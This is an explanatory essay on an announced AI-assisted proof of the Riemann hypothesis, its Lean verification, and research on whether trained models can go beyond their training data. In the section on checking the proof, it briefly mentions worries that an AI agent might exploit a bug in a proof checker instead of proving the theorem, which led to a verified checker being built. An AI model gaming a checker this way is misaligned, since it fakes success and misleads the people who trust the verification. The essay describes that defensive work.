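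Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Hugh Montgomery's 1973 techniques for studying the zeros assumed the hypothesis was true. Four mathematicians had recently made them work without that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The argument uses a quadratic form, an expression that can take positive and negative values. Zeros on the line contribute positive directions to the form, and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Mathematicians can calculate the form's average size and spread from the primes, and these guarantee a minimum number of positive directions.

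This is recombination, though James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had also needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. He saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic did not expect one either. Even a share of 100 per cent would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and the exceptions could be too thinly spread to affect the percentage. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but their share of the whole numbers shrinks towards zero as you count higher.

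The August argument was easy to communicate. Anthropic's mathematicians summarised it in a short note, and within about three weeks Lamzouri gave a talk on it in Bonn for a general mathematical audience, titled *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge's November announcement was four pages long and came with the Lean files but no conventional paper. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the following day, certifies four things:

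1. The theorem is the right one. It uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. What the files prove is exactly that theorem. Two separate programs compared the statements.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

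Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof covers the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions as well.

One of the checkers, con-leche, was only months old. Breitner wrote it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). He has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The version bundled with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in Alpöge's files, but a newer version accepted all 1.47 million declarations in just over three minutes.

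Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

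### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The only detailed account of the collaboration is Alpöge's own, and he works for the company that makes Claude. In passages quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result that Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics, so an AI may have produced the starting point.

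In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing. The August attempt offers a rough comparison. Claude got a partial result then with encouragement from a non-mathematician, and later got the whole theorem with Alpöge. But the model may have improved in between, and OpenAI's October results were not available in August, so the difference does not measure what Alpöge added.

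### How the argument works, as far as people can follow it

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate concerns a weighted count of primes and their powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(n)(y/n − 1) for all whole numbers n up to y gives approximately

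y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π,

where γ is about 0.577. When y is 10, the sum is 9.114 and the formula gives 9.092. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference always stays within about 0.046√y, apart from a negligible correction, which allows 0.146 in this case. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to the difference, and the height of the wave would grow like y<sup>0.6</sup>.

The proof then goes as follows.

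1. Show that the difference stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √y throughout certain windows, each running from some number Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>. One window might run from 10,000 to a million, and there are windows as far out as anyone likes. (The proof does this for a combination of several such sums.)
2. Show that a zero to the right of the critical line would break the ceiling in some window. There are therefore no zeros on that side.
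3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from the negative even numbers, a zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Step 1 is the hard part. Alpöge describes his approach as a descendant of a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov builds a function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated at least 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

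Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in the chain imitates one more repeat. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum up to X, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion is the most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

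Controlling such long chains takes a lot of existing theory. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a body of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with highly symmetric functions.

Written explanations are still incomplete. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, produced a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a later 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which identifies the steps assumed without proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to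 hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Did it need new mathematics?

Few people expected a proof this soon. Mowshowitz notes that just before it appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in March the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. In October Tao said the problem was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

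The October forecast was wrong, but the March one may have been half right. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, but its use of chains of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's method could well be a new connection. Maynard's doubts in August were about the methods Claude had used then, and the November proof took a different approach.

### Twelve fields in one proof

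Zador, a neuroscientist, had heard mathematicians say that AI proofs draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones. To test this, he and Claude compared five proofs that exist in Lean. AI helped find two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. People found the other three, the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

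He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. His first measure is the effective number of fields. A proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields scores 4, while one with 97 per cent of its steps in a single field scores just over 1. His second measure is the share of links that connect different fields, where a link is one step using another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 effective fields and 29 per cent of its links between fields.

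Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. He also assigned the steps of the Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than the rest. The results may also depend on how much background each proof includes. Alpöge's files build whole theories that Mathlib lacked, which adds steps in those fields, whereas a proof that can import its background may look narrower. With only five proofs, it is hard to separate the effect of using AI from the nature of the problem, since the Riemann hypothesis might need many fields whoever proves it.

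One would expect breadth from recombination, and it fits the idea that a model trained on the whole literature can combine tools that no single specialist knows all of. But breadth doesn't show whether anyone had combined those tools before. A new concept doesn't need breadth either, since Galois's groups of permutations came out of one old question about equations. Zador himself likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further than a person could. The 650 failed ideas in August fit that comparison better than the November proof does, because Alpöge had steered Claude towards a particular analogy for the proof.

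### What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without understanding the ideas that made it true, and readers could check those ideas themselves. The number theorist Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

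Persiflage disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Persiflage compares it to a proof Alpöge found in an infinite library, which everyone can now try to read. A reader of the blog adds that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. The comparison is imperfect, because the people who wrote that proof understood its individual parts.

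Readable arguments can also be wrong. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written attempt to prove the hypothesis became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement, though Masullo considered it far from ready. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

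De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing on what mathematicians want from a proof than on whether this one succeeds. The Lean check establishes that the hypothesis is true, but as Kevin Buzzard said in a remark McBurnett quotes, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao argued in a summer lecture that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting the result, which includes explaining it and finding the theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) similarly proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations". Forshaw reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided what to do about its $1 million Riemann hypothesis prize, whose rules predate AI.

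Yates thinks this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The shock was similar, but mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann proof was correct and are still working out its main steps, whereas Go players recognised move 37 at once as a shoulder hit and doubted that it was any good.

Until they have done so, the proof's place on the four-step scale is provisional. An idea has to be stated clearly before anyone can search the literature for earlier versions of it, and number theorists have to recognise an approach before they can say whether they had dismissed it. The methods they have identified so far, including Stepanov's method and theta lifts, suggest recombination. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and McBurnett reports his view that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem. A short proof that needs only known tools would confirm that this was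 recombination, but if it depends on a new definition, mathematicians will have to check whether the 17 million lines already contained that definition without naming it.

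## Can a trained system go beyond its data? The arguments

Mathematicians may yet find that the Riemann proof only combines known tools. Some sceptics would say they could have predicted this. They reason that training fits a network to its data and that a fitted model is reliable only near that data, so anything the network seems to discover must be a rearrangement of known methods.

Training fits a network to data, but the data need not come from people. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games it played against itself, and some of those games contained corner sequences that professionals did not know. The argument that a trained system cannot go beyond what people know is stronger against language models, which learn first from text that people wrote.

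The conclusion also does not follow from the claim about reliability. A system that is usually wrong can still make a discovery if something picks out its correct answers, as the rules of Go and the Lean checker do. Besides, the conclusion is about methods, while closeness to the data describes cases, so a network could find a new method for a very familiar kind of problem.

### Are new cases ever inside the data?

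The claim that models are reliable only near their data brings to mind a curve drawn through points on a graph, which can be trusted between the points but is a guess beyond them. Balestriero and colleagues challenge this picture using the convex hull, the shape without dents that surrounds the training points. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

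Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside, because it equals half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside, even though both its coordinates are within the range of the data.

A new point is more likely to fall outside the hull of the data when there are more dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the data set has more than about 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d points.

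| Dimensions | Points needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 20 | 51 |
| 50 | 670,000 |
| 100 | 11 trillion |
| 3,072 (a small colour photograph) | 10<sup>459</sup> |

The reason, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, is that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary. The region within the outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains about 10 per cent of a disc's area, but 99.4 per cent of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

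Real photographs are not scattered evenly, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in three standard image collections. Image classifiers work well on new pictures, almost all of which are outside the hull, so being outside the hull cannot by itself make a model unreliable.

This test measures little, as Go shows. AlphaGo's input describes the board in ones and zeros, so every position is a corner of a many-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners, so every new position is outside the hull of all earlier ones, even if it differs from a familiar position by one unimportant stone.

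An obvious objection is that we can tell little from raw inputs about how a network represents a case. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in every pixel and still produce similar values inside the network. Balestriero and colleagues ran a test on these internal values, using random selections from the 512 in a network trained on a large photograph collection. With ten values, 90 per cent of new photographs were inside the hull, but with 30 only 1 per cent were.

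Bonnasse-Gahot got the opposite result by compressing a network's last layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. In this compressed form, most new cases were inside the hull.

The two results are compatible because whether a new point lies inside the hull of the data depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a new point on a circle is outside the hull of the known points when its position is given by two coordinates, but it usually falls between two of them when its position is given by an angle. Checking whether a point is inside the hull therefore cannot establish whether a network has gone beyond its data.

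The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that networks become less reliable as cases become less like their training data. AlphaFold 3 still predicted ATP in binding sites that had been altered so that they could no longer hold it, and KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. But a system that produces many doubtful suggestions can still find something new if it can test them and one of them is right.

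### Does reinforcement learning create strategies or select them?

Researchers can measure whether a language model ever produces the right answer. Developers first train a "base model" on text. They may then apply reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check. This second stage makes models much better at mathematics, but it may do so only by making them more likely to use methods they already had.

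The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Researchers do not know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. They then average over all the problems.

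The choice of k affects the result. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent. Training has made the model more dependable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table gives the paper's results for a model with about 7 billion parameters on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

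| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem American contest, a base model eventually solved 23 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning "remains bounded by" that of their base models. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised performance regardless of how many attempts were allowed per problem.

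Their tables do not uniformly support this conclusion. On an easier set of 500 problems, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2 per cent, and all six reinforcement learning methods they compared scored slightly higher, between 96.4 and 97.4 per cent. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also explain why their result differs from AlphaGo Zero's. There are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model could not learn from random play. It has to start from what it learned from human text, which keeps it close to familiar reasoning.

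The arithmetic of the reward adds another difference. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets the score

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Self-play in Go avoids this, because every game has a winner however badly both sides play.

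### Replies to Yue

Some critics thought the base models were reaching correct answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the same trained model when only answers counted. But luck is not the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues had also read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them.

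Averages can also hide progress. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. They also found that some problems a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems stopped being solvable.

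Training only on problems the model had not yet solved raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 American contest, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, it gained at most 0.4 percentage points. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the extension is small.

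A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average would fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time. So when a problem "becomes solvable", the model may have been able to solve it occasionally from the start.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from showing models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from a teacher, so this fits Yue's view that new methods have to come from outside. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work on longer, carefully controlled training (ProRL) as evidence that reinforcement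 learning can expand the range of problems a model solves.

### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

Experiments with artificial tasks can control what a model knows beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to calculate two functions, f and g, but saw no examples of the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught it the combination, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models could do each part of a task, but reinforcement learning taught them to chain three to five parts only if they had already seen examples that chained two.

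According to Qu, a model must sometimes produce a complete solution by chance, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. In tests on three small language models, some performed each separate skill reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples combining the skills was enough to start the learning. AlphaProof's practice on simpler variants of a hard problem serves much the same purpose.

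Models can also learn kinds of solution they have not practised. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The study sorts solutions by how their parts fit together. For example, (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) joins two separate calculations, while 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) puts one inside another. Reinforcement learning helped the model with arrangements absent from its training, although it remained weak at some deeply nested ones.

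Studies of networks' internal workings give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning but clear by the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. Its internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed, while its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent.

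Bangera and Gupta conclude that the knowledge was already there, but pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. The increase amounts to three more problems out of 128, too few to show whether the model learned something new. Their earliest measurements came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they would have missed any change before that.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more dependable. It can also teach the model to combine them in new ways if the model occasionally produces a complete solution. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

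Calling a solution "already in the base model" can also make a discovery sound smaller than it was. Yue and colleagues concede that, with astronomically many attempts, even random text would contain the right argument. AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a small probability before the search chose it. If a solution appears once in a billion attempts, the base model contains it only in the sense that a library of random books does, and most of the work of discovery is making that solution likely.

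### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept much of the sceptics' case against systems that imitate people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data, and that developers have nearly used up the best of that data.

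Human ratings also limit what a system can learn, because a system rewarded for an expert's approval cannot learn a strategy the expert underrates. The commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake would have rated it poorly, but AlphaGo's self-play training rewarded only winning.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is for systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions. A tutoring program could use students' exam results as its reward, and a program that designs materials could use measured strength. The data generated this way can keep improving as the system improves. Their example is AlphaProof, which they say began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

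Silver and Sutton also suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these stages by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a machine would have to do the same.

They concede that reinforcement learning had its great successes in simulations with exact rules and clear rewards, and that these methods did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect newer systems to handle such problems, but feedback can be much slower outside a simulation. A program can play millions of games of Go in days, while a drug trial takes years.

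Learning from experience can also leave gaps of its own, as KataGo's weakness with large rings showed. AlphaProof's experience depended heavily on people, who had written the original problems and Mathlib.

"Human data" also includes both records of what people think and records of what they have measured. AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, without acting in the world, and became better at ranking protein shapes than an expert-designed energy function. A system can therefore outperform human theories by fitting human measurements.

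NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a talk in which Sutton went further, saying that language models, unlike babies, cannot generate new knowledge through experience. If he meant that they cannot generate new knowledge at all, his claim is hard to reconcile with the unit distance disproof, assuming a new theorem counts as new knowledge. He may still be right that they cannot do so through experience, because a model can reason its way to a theorem without learning anything lasting from the effort.

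### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Philosophers have asked a related question about what makes an idea creative. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, uses the definition of the philosopher Margaret Boden, for whom a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- combinational, which joins familiar ideas in new ways
- exploratory, which finds something new within an existing way of thinking
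- transformational, which changes the way of thinking itself.

Combinational creativity closely matches recombination on the four-step scale. A new corner sequence in Go is exploratory, since players already knew what a corner sequence was. Transformational creativity is closest to a new concept, but Boden defines a way of thinking by what a social group finds familiar and values. Overturning a group's firm belief might therefore count as transformational even if the new idea has familiar parts.

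In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned the three kinds into tests for language models. Their transformational test included problems for which the method practised in training works badly. In training, a model might go through the cases to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, it has to count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. It is much easier to count all 3<sup>n</sup> words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout. When n is 5, the answer is 243 − 3, or 240.

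Reinforcement learning helped models with harder versions of familiar problems, but much less with combining skills and hardly at all with changing method. But these were early models, and later systems have solved far harder problems. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is also a standard technique, so success on this test would show flexibility, not transformation in Boden's sense.

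### Halina on insight in AlphaGo

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals because psychologists have careful tests for insight in creatures that cannot explain themselves. In one test, a raven sees food hanging from a long string. Some ravens get the food on the first trial by pulling up a length of string, standing on it and pulling again. Researchers who credit these birds with insight say that they try out actions in their minds before acting, and that they understand general properties of objects that hold in other situations.

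Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its tree search tries moves in simulated games before the program plays one, and can lead it to moves its training did not favour. But AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners of the board. People can adjust to this rule at once, but AlphaGo could not, because it had learned only the standard game.

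Halina nonetheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity within Go. Players learn through proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which can make them overlook exceptions. AlphaGo sometimes crawled along the second line to its advantage, and it often left corner sequences unfinished to play elsewhere.

Her case is good if transformation means changing how a community thinks. But AlphaGo itself had no proverbs to overturn, and the players revised their own ideas after studying its games. By the stricter test of whether an idea has familiar parts, its moves departed from human practice but were not new concepts.

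Halina's criteria give a different result for language models. The unit distance disproof applied number theory to a geometry problem, a transfer between fields that AlphaGo could not have made. This is closer to the general understanding she found missing, although it stays within mathematics.

### Does search deserve credit?

The forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* raises the question of whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move less creative. Go has far too many positions for a program to check them all, so AlphaGo's search had to rely on what its networks had learned. A program that did check every possibility would deserve little credit for insight.

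It would also be inconsistent to admire a raven for trying out actions in its mind and dismiss a program for doing something similar. The amount of search does not affect whether a move is new, though it does matter when judging skill. A person who finds a move after considering ten shows better judgement than a program that needs 100,000 tries.

### Is human discovery any different?

Defenders of AI often reply to the sceptics that people mostly recombine known ideas too. The evidence supports this for ordinary research, where the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, for instance, mostly combined existing methods. A definition of discovery that excludes recombination would imply that most scientists have never made a discovery.

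This reply removes a double standard, but it does not show that machines can do what Turing and Galois did, and a sceptic can fairly ask for an example from a machine. There is no clear example, but this is weak evidence of a limit because such ideas are so rare. If one in a thousand expert results contained a new concept, and machines were as inventive as experts, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance that 100 machine results contained none.
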